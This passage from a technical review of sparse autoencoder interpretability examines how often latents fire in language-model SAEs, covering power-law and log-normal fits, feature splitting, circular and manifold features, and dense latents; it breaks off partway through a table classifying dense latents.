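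If all latents fired equally often, as in the toy model, a histogram of log density would have a single bar. Under a power law $p_i = C\,i^{-a}$, the number of latents with a density above $p$ is $(C/p)^{1/a}$, so for $a = 1$ this number grows tenfold with each tenfold drop in $p$. The histogram rises steadily to the left and stops at the rarest latent without forming a hump. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the density is Gaussian, gives a symmetrical hump.

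Bricken and colleagues used these histograms to judge their SAEs while developing the method. They expected a language model to have features across a wide range of densities, with the rare ones harder to find because they appear less often in the training data. The histograms did cover a wide range. One SAE's histogram had peaks near $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$, and the second may have been two peaks, at about $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. A latent with a density of $10^{-5}$ fires about 80,000 times in the 8 billion activation vectors used for training, and one at $10^{-7}$ fires about 800 times.

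### The ultralow-density cluster

Bricken and colleagues concluded that the ultralow-density cluster, which peaks near $10^{-7}$, was probably an artifact of training the SAE rather than the large population of extremely rare features that would support superposition theory. They reported informally that almost all of the latents in the denser cluster were interpretable and almost none in the ultralow cluster were. The two clusters overlapped in density when the SAE had many latents and a strong L1 penalty, but they separated once the researchers also looked at each latent's bias and at how well its encoder and decoder directions matched. With longer training, more of the ultralow latents stopped firing.

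Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated Bricken and colleagues' work and described the results in a comment published with their paper. About 60% of his latents fell in an ultralow cluster, which he defined as latents with a density below $10^{-4}$. In the 4,096-latent SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the share was about 7%. The two projects reset inactive latents differently during training, which may explain some of the gap.

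Nanda also found that the ultralow latents had nearly identical encoder directions, so they were all detecting the same thing. On one input, 95% of them fired together. But their decoder directions were scattered. A second SAE with a different random seed learned the same encoder direction, which suggested to Nanda that the direction was a real property of the model, though he could not work out what it meant. When he forced an SAE to avoid that direction, a new ultralow cluster formed around another one.

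These findings are consistent if the shared direction comes from the model and the SAE causes many latents to align with it. An L1 penalty pushes useless latents to fire as rarely as possible, and many of them could do so by learning the same encoder direction. Removing the whole cluster barely changed how well Nanda's SAE reconstructed the activations. Whatever the cause, it would be a mistake to count thousands of latents that share one encoder direction as thousands of rare features.

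The second peak also depends on the method. Gao, la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, and measured densities over 15 million tokens. They found that the logarithm of density had a single peak and was roughly Gaussian. Their training gave extra updates to any latent that had not fired for 10 million tokens, so the far left of the histogram still partly reflects the training procedure.

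### Recent SAE collections

In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 language models (270 million to 27 billion parameters). In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) measured latent densities on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens such as those that mark the start of a text. Across model sizes and depths, most latents fired rarely and the density distributions had long tails.

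The number of frequently firing latents in these histograms depends partly on how the SAE was trained. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on latents that fire often, and an aggressive version of it removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens, the threshold above which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent dense. If the model has features that are active on a fifth of all tokens, an SAE trained this way has to represent them differently, for example by splitting them among several latents. The absence of dense latents in such an SAE is therefore no evidence about whether the model has dense features.

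McDougall and colleagues also scored how interpretable the latents were. A language model wrote a description of each latent from examples, and the score depended on how well a model could use the description to pick out text on which the latent fired. Rarer latents scored slightly higher. This suggests that the rare latents in these SAEs, on the low-density side of the histogram, are mostly not the uninterpretable kind that Bricken and colleagues found.

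*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, uses TopK SAEs with 50 or 100 active latents and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of the SAEs. These settings fix the mean density in advance, as with the GPT-2 SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues.

### From latents to features

A latent's density can differ from the density of the feature it seems to represent, as Bricken and colleagues' example of Arabic script shows. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their training data, so if the model has a single feature for it, that feature should have about the same density. But the SAE with 4,096 latents had at least four that responded to Arabic and related scripts. The main one missed the prefix "al-" in several examples, and another fired in exactly those places. When the tokenizer had split an Arabic character into two tokens, one latent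 fired on the first token and another on the second. A histogram of latent densities shows these latents separately, and most of them are probably rarer than the script itself.

This is feature splitting, and it may affect common features more than rare ones. *Position* (2025), which calls for SAEs to give consistent results across training runs, reports an experiment on synthetic clusters with very unequal probabilities. The number of latents devoted to a cluster of probability $p$ grew as $p^{1.256}$, so a cluster 100 times as common as another would get about 325 times as many latents. If those latents divided the cluster's inputs evenly among themselves, each would fire only about a third as often as a latent of the rarer cluster, and the histogram would reverse the true order. The effect may be weaker in real SAEs, because the experiment used extreme frequencies (a power law with exponent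 2).

The threshold for counting a latent as active also changes its density. When the main Arabic latent was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were in Arabic script, compared with 98% when its activation was above 5. Counting only strong activations would lower the latent's density and make it a better detector of Arabic script. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports that setting small activations to zero can make latents more specific without adding much to the reconstruction error. There is no agreed cut-off, and ReLU SAEs, where any value above zero counts as active, will tend to give higher densities than SAEs with a threshold.

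Dead latents are a further problem because their measured frequency is zero, which cannot be plotted on a logarithmic scale. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents, respectively, were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. A dead latent might be wasted capacity, or it might represent a feature too rare to appear in the sample.

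The histogram also depends on the width of the SAE. Gao and colleagues found that the most common density falls as the number of latents grows with $k$ held constant. Part of this drop is unavoidable because the mean density must fall too. The trend can reverse when $k$ also changes. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which applied TopK SAEs to embeddings of scientific abstracts, reports a higher mean density in its larger SAE than in its smaller ones.

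Bricken and colleagues' comparison is more informative because they kept the L1 penalty constant and let the number of active latents vary. Wider SAEs learned more latents, including rarer ones. Bricken and colleagues took this as a sign that even their widest SAE had not captured all the features of a one-layer model. Feature splitting could also produce part of this trend, since each part of a split feature fires less often than the whole.

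### How common a concept must be to get a latent

Templeton and colleagues instead started from concepts whose frequency they could count in text and checked whether each had a latent.

For each concept, the researchers gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded the five most active latents on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent from examples of its activity, and a human rater decided whether the explanation was specific to the concept. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists would not count as a latent for Feynman. To relate coverage to frequency, the researchers used 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). They counted how often each name appeared as a separate word in data similar to the SAEs' training data. The count includes some false matches,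 such as "lead" used as a verb.

Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. In each SAE, a concept had an even chance of having a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, and this threshold was similar in all four categories. For the largest SAE, with about 12 million live latents, the threshold was roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. When the researchers multiplied frequency by the number of live latents, the coverage curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided, rising in an S-shape on a logarithmic scale.

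By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to have one for something mentioned once in a billion tokens. Templeton and colleagues add that if an SAE needs a fixed number of occurrences of a feature to learn it, the training data must also grow in proportion to the number of latents.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests, speculatively, that Zipf's law may explain why the frequency a concept needs for an SAE to learn it is roughly proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of live latents. If the concept of rank $r$ has frequency $C/r^a$, and an SAE learns the most common concepts first, then the rarest concept it learns has frequency $C/N^a$. A threshold proportional to $1/N$ then implies that $a$ is about 1. This would estimate the exponent without counting how often latents fire. But the estimate rests on three SAEs covering an elevenfold range of $N$, and the threshold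 could also depend on how much data each SAE saw. The frequencies are also those of names, and a latent for a city may fire on text that describes the city without naming it.

A model can have a feature even if the SAE has no latent for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. The reconstruction may also represent a feature through a combination of latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. SAEs therefore tend to undercount rare features, which appear on the left side of a density histogram.

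### What the exponent changes

The exponent affects superposition a good deal. Take 16,384 features, and let the most common one fire on 40% of tokens:

$$p_i = 0.4\, i^{-a}$$

The mean L0 is the sum of all the $p_i$.

| Exponent $a$ | Mean L0 | Share from the ten most common features | Features that fire on at least 1% of tokens | Rarest feature fires once in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 102 | 2% | 1,600 | 320 tokens |
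| 1 | 4.1 | 28% | 40 | 41,000 tokens |
| 1.2 | 1.9 | 51% | 21 | 285,000 tokens |

The standard deviation of the interference is about 0.26 for $a = 0.5$ and 0.05 for $a = 1$, assuming random directions in 500 dimensions and strengths drawn from the toy model's uniform distribution. A steeper curve therefore produces less interference in total, but a larger share of it comes from a few common features. A network could give each of the ten most common features its own dimension, leaving 490 for the rest. This would cut the variance of the interference among the other features by about 27% for $a = 1$, but for $a = 0.5$ the loss of ten dimensions would cancel the benefit.

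A density can't exceed 1, so even if the most common of 16,384 latents fired on every token, a strict $1/i$ curve (the $a = 1$ row) would give a mean L0 of only about 10. Many SAEs of that size have an L0 of 50 or more, so their curves must be flatter, either among the most common latents or throughout. The Gemma Scope 2 penalty flattens them further. If an SAE has an L0 of 100 and no latent fires on more than 10% of tokens, at least 1,000 latents must fire on some tokens.

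### Fitted exponents

Two studies have fitted a power law to the densities of latents. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed SAEs released by Gao and colleagues and fitted

$$p_i \propto \frac{1}{(i+\beta)^{a}}$$

For activations from GPT-2 Small, $a$ was about 1.0 and $\beta$ about 6.8. The offset $\beta$ flattens the top of the curve, so the most common latent is only about twice as common as the tenth, rather than ten times as common as under a plain $1/i$ law. With this offset, 16,384 latents could have a mean L0 of up to about 60. The fit had an $R^2$ (the share of variance that the curve explains) of 0.982 overall and 0.996 between ranks 100 and 20,000. Beyond rank 20,000, latents were rarer than the curve predicts.

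Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted straight lines to log density against log rank for three TopK SAEs trained on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. The exponents ranged from 1.00 to 1.20, with $R^2$ between 0.868 and 0.887, and the largest SAE had a slightly shallower slope. Here too, the rarest latents fell well below the line. The bottom of the curve is poorly measured because the sample was only 100,000 tokens, in which a latent with a density of $10^{-5}$ would have fired about once. The SAEs were trained on 50 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Bricken and colleagues.

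Peter and Søgaard regard their fits as strong evidence for a power law, but $R^2$ is a weak test here because sorting any set of densities produces a smooth falling curve, and a straight line will fit much of it. A short calculation shows that if the densities of many latents are exactly log-normal, a straight line through the whole log-log rank plot has an $R^2$ of about 0.82, however wide the distribution. Peter and Søgaard's values are only a little higher. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* describes a theoretical case of the same ambiguity, in which random grammars produce log-normal word frequencies that resemble a power law with a slowly changing exponent.

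Ayonrinde's fit is much closer, but neither study compared a power law with a log-normal on the same data. Gao and colleagues described their densities as log-normal based on the shape of the histogram. The two descriptions agree for common latents and differ for rare ones. The hump in the histograms and the shortfall at the end of the rank plots are the same departure from a power law, which has no hump. A single power law over the whole range is therefore wrong for latents, and a log-normal is the better rough description of the histogram.

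The question is still open for features, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's features to fit the exponent to. Ayonrinde attributes the shortfall to SAE training, in which a latent that fires rarely gets few updates, becomes less useful, and fires even less. He proposes an extra training loss to rescue such latents, and a type of SAE that forces the number of firings to follow the fitted Zipf curve, though the densities of such an SAE can't serve as evidence for Zipf's law. Templeton and colleagues' coverage curve also supports his explanation. If features followed a power law but SAEs missed a growing share of them below some frequency, the latents they did find could easily form a hump.

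Training progressively wider SAEs could separate these explanations. If the hump reflects the features themselves, it should stop moving left once the SAE has learned most of them, whereas it should keep moving if it reflects the limit of what the SAE can learn. So far it has kept moving, but the TopK SAEs had a constant number of active latents as width grew, which lowers densities under either explanation.

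## Graded strengths and multi-dimensional features

A firing frequency treats a latent as either on or off. This suits a feature such as whether a token is in Arabic script, but the formality of a text comes in degrees, so a feature for it would need a strength. The days of the week form a cycle, and no arrangement along a single line keeps every pair of neighbouring days equally close. A network needs at least two dimensions to represent them as a cycle.

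In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, features have graded strengths, but mathematical accounts of computation in superposition, where a network calculates with overlapping features instead of only storing them, usually assume on/off (Boolean) features. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues construct a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of $m$ on/off features. It needs about $m^{2/3}$ neurons, up to logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) deals with ANDs of $k$ features at a time. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) still describes activations as a matrix multiplied by a sparse vector of zeros and ones.

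Interference is much easier to filter out when features are either on or off. In the earlier example of 10,000 features that each fire once in a thousand inputs, active features had uniformly distributed strengths, and the threshold that filtered out interference also removed a third of them. If every active feature instead has a strength of exactly 1, the interference rises from 0.08 to 0.14 and the same rule puts the threshold at 0.57, but only about one in a thousand active features falls below it. Results for Boolean features may therefore overstate how well real networks can filter out interference if many real features are weak when active.

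### How strongly latents fire

Nobody can observe the strengths of a real model's features directly, so the evidence again comes from latents. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that about 21 latents were active at once on average. The strongest accounted for about 49% of the total strength and the second for about 10%, and the rest were much more even. The strongest of 21 would account for only about 9% if all strengths came from the toy model's uniform distribution, and about 17% if they came from an exponential distribution. The toy distribution is clearly too even, although some of the inequality could arise because latents differ in their typical strengths.

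Such inequality is a problem for weak features because strong ones can interfere with them. By these figures, the strongest latent is about 23 times as strong as a typical one outside the top two. If the latents had random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, interference from the strongest latent alone would be about 80% of the typical latent's own strength. The measured overlaps with the strongest latent averaged 0.18, which is larger than random directions would give, although many were near zero.

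Total activity is also concentrated in a small share of latents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) averaged each latent's strength over all inputs, including those on which it was inactive. In the median SAE, 3.3% of the latents accounted for half of the total and 26.6% accounted for 90%. This average depends on density as well as strength, and differences in density could explain most of the concentration. Under the curve that Ayonrinde fitted to latent densities, about 2% of 16,384 latents would account for half of all firings, and therefore for half of the total activity if every firing were equally strong.

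Weak activations are harder to interpret than strong ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested this on SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, with an odd-one-out task. Evaluators saw five short texts and had to find the one on which a latent did not fire. The latent fired at a similar strength on the other four. People averaged 65% accuracy, and 78% for the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance, so weak activations were not just noise.

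In a second version, the latent fired on all five texts, but one text came from a different part of the latent's strength range. If a latent stood for a single on/off feature, its strength would be meaningless and the evaluator could only guess. If it stood for a graded feature, very different strengths should be easy to tell apart, whether the odd text was the strong one or the weak one. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among the strongest ones 51% of the time, but a strong example among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Paulo and Belrose rule out the possibility that most latents are on/off with a single meaning, but they also found no clear evidence of perfectly graded latents.

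The asymmetry would make sense if strong examples resemble one another and weak ones are a mixture. Strong examples would then not stand out among weak ones. Superposition could produce such a mixture, because interference from unrelated features can push a latent slightly above its threshold. A few latents have two separate peaks in their distribution of strengths, as expected from an on/off feature plus some weak false alarms. *ContextBench* (2025) includes five of these among 205 latents and notes that earlier work described them as particularly high quality. The 205 latents were chosen by hand, so the proportion doesn't show how common two-peaked latents are.

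Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, removed graded strengths. They kept the $k$ largest latents on each token, as in a TopK SAE, and set each of them to 1. Most of their experiments used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. The average latent became easier to interpret, but substituting the binary version into the language model harmed its predictions more than substituting the ordinary version did. In one layer, the most frequent binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens, whereas no latent in the ordinary version fired on more than 10%. The very frequent latents tended to be hard to interpret. Quirke and colleagues suspect that these latents encode information that weak activations would otherwise carry. If so, how often a latent fires depends partly on whether the method allows its strength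 to vary.

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a better result for on/off latents, with no significant increase in reconstruction error and no buildup of dense latents. But its training objective, like the penalty in Gemma Scope 2, is designed to suppress dense latents. Some applied work avoids the problem by ignoring how strongly latents fire. For example, *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) by default records only whether each latent fired, on the grounds that strength is not yet well understood.

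### Days of the week

Showing that a feature needs several dimensions means ruling out that it is several simpler features studied together. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Their examples are latitude and longitude, which might be independent, and breeds of dog, which might never occur together. A circle is irreducible because, however one turns the axes, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, and no straight line contains more than two of its points. Real data never fits these definitions exactly, so they measured how close each candidate came to being reducible.

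Engels et al. used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for multi-dimensional features. An SAE should spread a circular feature over many latents with similar decoder directions, so they grouped latents by that similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days of the week, months and years of the 20th century formed circles in the correct order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on a combined score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component was an intensity that set the circle's radius, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

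To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29, and GPT-2 answered only 8, even though it also has a circle. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

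It is more doubtful that the points between two days have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved a day by similar amounts. Moving a day halfway towards its neighbour changed the time that the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

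Sentences that were uncertain about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not produce activations in the gaps between days either. Their activations moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed on one day's side. Gupta and colleagues conclude that weekdays are seven discrete states arranged in a circle. They acknowledge that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete, and leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

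If they are right, the weekdays are much like seven graded features that never fire together and share two dimensions. This arrangement would resemble the toy model's pentagon, except that the toy features were independent and their order had no meaning.

### Counting characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model must estimate how many characters the current line already contains. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, to look for latents that depended on the count. They found ten latents that each fired over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, with two or three active at a time.

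Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Such a curve is called a feature manifold, which is any curve or surface along which a network represents a continuous variable. A test for a single direction would have missed it, because a linear readout predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Along a straight line, 150 distinguishable values require either very large activations or very small gaps between neighbours. A curve through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart while all activations stay about the same size.

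Deleting the six-dimensional subspace greatly changed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a more precise test, the researchers took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the part of the activation that represented the character count with the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line.

### The same variable can look sparse or dense

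Suppose a network represents an angle $\theta$ on every token as the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and all angles are equally likely. One could describe this circle with 100 latents, each active on a different arc of 3.6 degrees. Each latent then has a density of 1%, and exactly one is active on any token.

Two signed coordinates can also describe the circle. Latents can't be negative, so each coordinate needs one latent for positive values and one for negative values. That makes four latents, with two active at a time. Each fires on half of all tokens, well above the 10% threshold for a dense latent in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. The four latents reproduce the circle exactly, and the hundred latents have a mean squared error of about 0.03%.

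The interference with other features is the same in both cases, because it depends on the sum of $p\,E[x^2]$ over the latents:

$$100 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 1, \qquad 4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$$

The first description looks sparse because it splits a variable that is always present among many latents that are active on different inputs. The latents' low densities do not mean that the variable takes up little representational space.

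Training favours the first description because it has one active latent instead of two and a lower L1 penalty, at 1 compared with an average of $4/\pi \approx 1.27$. An SAE with enough latents may therefore learn rarely active latents for a variable that is always present. In practice, SAEs seem to mix the two descriptions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* tested five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B with concepts such as temperature, colour and years. Many overlapping latents covered each concept, far more than its number of dimensions required. Some latents for years responded to the same final digit in every decade. The number of latents an SAE allows to be active also affects which description it learns.

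### Whether manifolds absorb an SAE's latents

If dividing a circle more finely keeps lowering the loss, a larger SAE might spend its extra latents on circles it already represents instead of on new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analyse this as a problem of allocation. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, which real features violate to some extent. The expected loss is then

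$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is the number of latents devoted to it, and $L_i$ is the loss that remains when it is active. An on/off feature needs only one latent. If all features were on/off, an SAE with $N$ latents would learn the $N$ most common ones.

The result changes if features are manifolds. Michaud and colleagues assume that frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on a manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$. The benefit of adding the $n$th latent to a manifold falls roughly as $n^{-(1+\beta)}$, while the benefit of discovering the $i$th feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the benefit of adding latents to a common manifold shrinks more slowly than the benefit of discovering new features, so latents accumulate on the common manifold.

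If every feature is a manifold of this kind, the best allocation is

$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

When $\beta < \alpha$, $\gamma$ is greater than 1, and the most common manifolds take a roughly constant share of the latents as the SAE grows. The number of features discovered then grows only as $N^{1/\gamma}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE with 100 times as many latents would discover only about 25 times as many features. When $\beta > \alpha$, the number discovered grows in proportion to $N$. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were on/off, yet an SAE with 100 million latents discovered just 3 million features.

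Michaud and colleagues then trained SAEs on artificial manifolds to see how the loss falls as latents are added. On a circle of fixed radius, the SAE used dozens of latents before the loss levelled off. On higher-dimensional spheres of fixed radius, it could use at least 10,000, and $\beta$ was about 0.05 for spheres of dimension six to eight. But when the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The SAEs had probably learned signed coordinates, the dense description of the circle described above. This may be because a ReLU latent fires when a projection exceeds a threshold. At a fixed radius, only points within a narrow range of angles exceed it. When the radius varies, a point far from the centre can exceed the threshold even if its angle is outside that range.

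Real manifolds seem to vary in radius, as the cones described by Engels and colleagues suggest. Michaud and colleagues consider this variation probably the strongest argument that manifolds won't cause the problem in practice. The ten character-count latents are also consistent with this argument, since two latents per dimension would allow twelve.

They leave open which case applies to real SAEs, because nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real model. In two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, log density fell with log rank at slopes of $-0.74$ and $-0.57$, which they interpret as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the slope as $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative and put the SAEs in the harmless case. The steeper fits by Ayonrinde and by Peter and Søgaard would give an $\alpha$ between about 0 and 0.2, which could be above or below a $\beta$ of 0.05. All of these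 estimates use the densities of latents, which manifolds would distort.

A more direct sign of piling up would be many latents pointing in almost the same direction. Neighbouring latents in the 100-latent circle have a cosine similarity of 0.998. Michaud and colleagues found few such near-duplicates in the Gemma SAEs. In one SAE they examined the latents whose nearest neighbour had a similarity above 0.97, and that neighbour was dead in every case. This is evidence against large pile-ups on circles and other low-dimensional manifolds. It is weaker evidence against pile-ups on higher-dimensional manifolds, where thousands of latents can fit without being nearly parallel.

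### Manifolds that are rare as wholes

Superposition theory can accommodate manifolds if each is absent from most inputs. Engels and colleagues restate the superposition hypothesis to describe activations as sums of many sparse, low-dimensional features in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The interference argument still works if the squared length of a manifold's contribution replaces the squared strength of a feature. A circle takes up two dimensions instead of one, but it interferes with other features only when it is active. The weekday circle meets the sparsity condition because most text does not mention a day of the week.

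The character count fits the sparsity assumption less well. In text with fixed line widths, every token has a position in its line, and Gurnee and colleagues describe the subspace for the count as densely active and therefore less suited to superposition. It is unknown how many other manifolds are densely active. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable multi-dimensional features, and could not tell whether their method had missed others or whether few exist.

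## Directions that are active on most tokens

Like the character count in line-wrapped text, a token's position in the text is a property that applies to every token. SAEs regularly learn latents that fire on a large share of tokens, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) recount that for a long time researchers often assumed these were noise. If these latents correspond to real features, those features violate the toy model's assumption that features are rare, and even a few of them could cause much of the interference.

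### Why SAEs learn dense latents at all

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why a penalty on activity doesn't rule out dense latents. Since the average L0 is the sum of the latents' densities, a penalty on L0 controls only the total. One latent that fires on half of all tokens incurs the same penalty as 500 latents that each fire on 0.1% of them. A TopK SAE likewise limits only the number of active latents. Training will therefore keep a dense latent if each firing improves the reconstruction enough. That requires a direction along which activations vary a lot on many tokens. Such a direction would be a property of the model, but the variation along it need not come from a single feature.

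Smith and colleagues then added a penalty that grows with the square of each latent's density. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, this removed most of the dense latents, made reconstruction only slightly worse, and changed the rest of the density histogram little. They were unsure whether this was an improvement. The dense latents might have been meaningful directions that nobody had interpreted, and the penalty might have split each one into several rarer latents that were just as hard to interpret, as a hundred rare latents can replace four dense ones on a circle.

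### The densest latents in GPT-2 Small

Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents by hand in several SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found the same few each time. The densest fired on about 40% of tokens, more strongly on tokens later in the text. The next fired on about 35%, more strongly on earlier tokens, excluding the first token. Another fired on about 20% and responded most strongly to repetitive sequences such as series of dates, chapter numbers and chess moves, although randomly sampled activations usually had no visible connection to repetition.

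A dense latent does not necessarily represent a dense feature. The third densest latent fired on about 30% of tokens, but its large values, typically between 14.6 and 14.8, occurred only on the first token of a text. Its other firings were much weaker and had no apparent meaning. Gao and colleagues conjecture that these were interference with the direction for the first token. If so, the feature is active on only one token per text, and nearly all of the latent's density is error.

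### Removing the dense subspace

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports a more direct test of whether dense latents come from the model or from SAE training. The researchers trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They removed each activation vector's component in that subspace and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they trained a third SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with both 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

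At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace learned far fewer dense latents than the original SAE or the control. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports a stronger result, in which no new dense latents appeared after that subspace was removed. Longer training didn't get rid of dense latents, since their number settled within about the first 100,000 steps.

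This rules out one kind of artifact, in which SAE training produces a certain number of dense latents regardless of the activations. Nanda's ultralow-density latents behaved more like such an artifact, because they came back around a new direction when he blocked the old one.

The experiment doesn't show that the subspace contains dense features. The control removed the same number of latents, but probably much less variance. A dense latent lowers an SAE's loss only along a direction where activations vary a lot, so removing the directions with the most variance might eliminate dense latents regardless of what caused the variance. A control that removed as much variance would be more convincing.

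Many rare features could also produce a dense direction together. If 100 features each fire independently on 1% of tokens, and their directions all lean slightly the same way, then on about 63% of tokens at least one of them fires and the component they share is present. A single dense latent could represent that component, and it would disappear when the subspace is removed, as in the experiment. To tell the two cases apart, one has to find out what the latents respond to and how the model uses them.

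### Two latents for one line

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. To measure this, the researchers defined an antipodality score for each latent,

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

where $e_i$ is the latent's encoder direction, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity. If another latent has both directions reversed, each cosine is $-1$ and the score is 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers found no such duplicates. Most latents with a density above 0.3 scored above 0.9. Density and antipodality also rose together in other SAEs that they checked, which included TopK and JumpReLU types and covered both GPT-2 and Gemma.

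An SAE's latents can't be negative, so it needs a pair of them to represent a signed variable, one for positive values and one for negative. This is also why it needs two latents for each coordinate of a circle. Even position in the text becomes a signed variable once the bias accounts for its average, whereas the toy model has no signed features.

According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the two latents of a pair never fire together. Their densities therefore add, so two latents that each have a density of 0.3 represent a line that is active on 60% of tokens. A histogram that counts latents separately makes signed variables look up to twice as sparse as they are.

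Gao and colleagues had also noticed opposite pairs, in which the rarer latent always seemed uninterpretable. They suspected an optimization failure in which the rarer latent cancels false firings of the denser one. Cancelling would require both latents to fire at once, which makes this explanation less likely, at least for the SAEs in the workshop paper.

The pairs may be peculiar to SAEs. Anthropic looked at the ten densest latents in a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of many layers from earlier activations, and found no opposite pairs. It argues that there was no reason to expect them, because transcoder latents represent steps in a computation rather than positions in a space. It found plausible interpretations for six of the ten, including latents for content words, newlines, commas and tokens unlikely to end a sentence. Anthropic presents these results as informal.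 Still, the ten latents remained dense even though the transcoder had 30 million latents, more than enough to split them into rarer ones.

### Six kinds of dense latent

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* examines what dense latents represent, using published JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 latents. It describes six classes of dense latents and gives an automatic test for each.

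| Class | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
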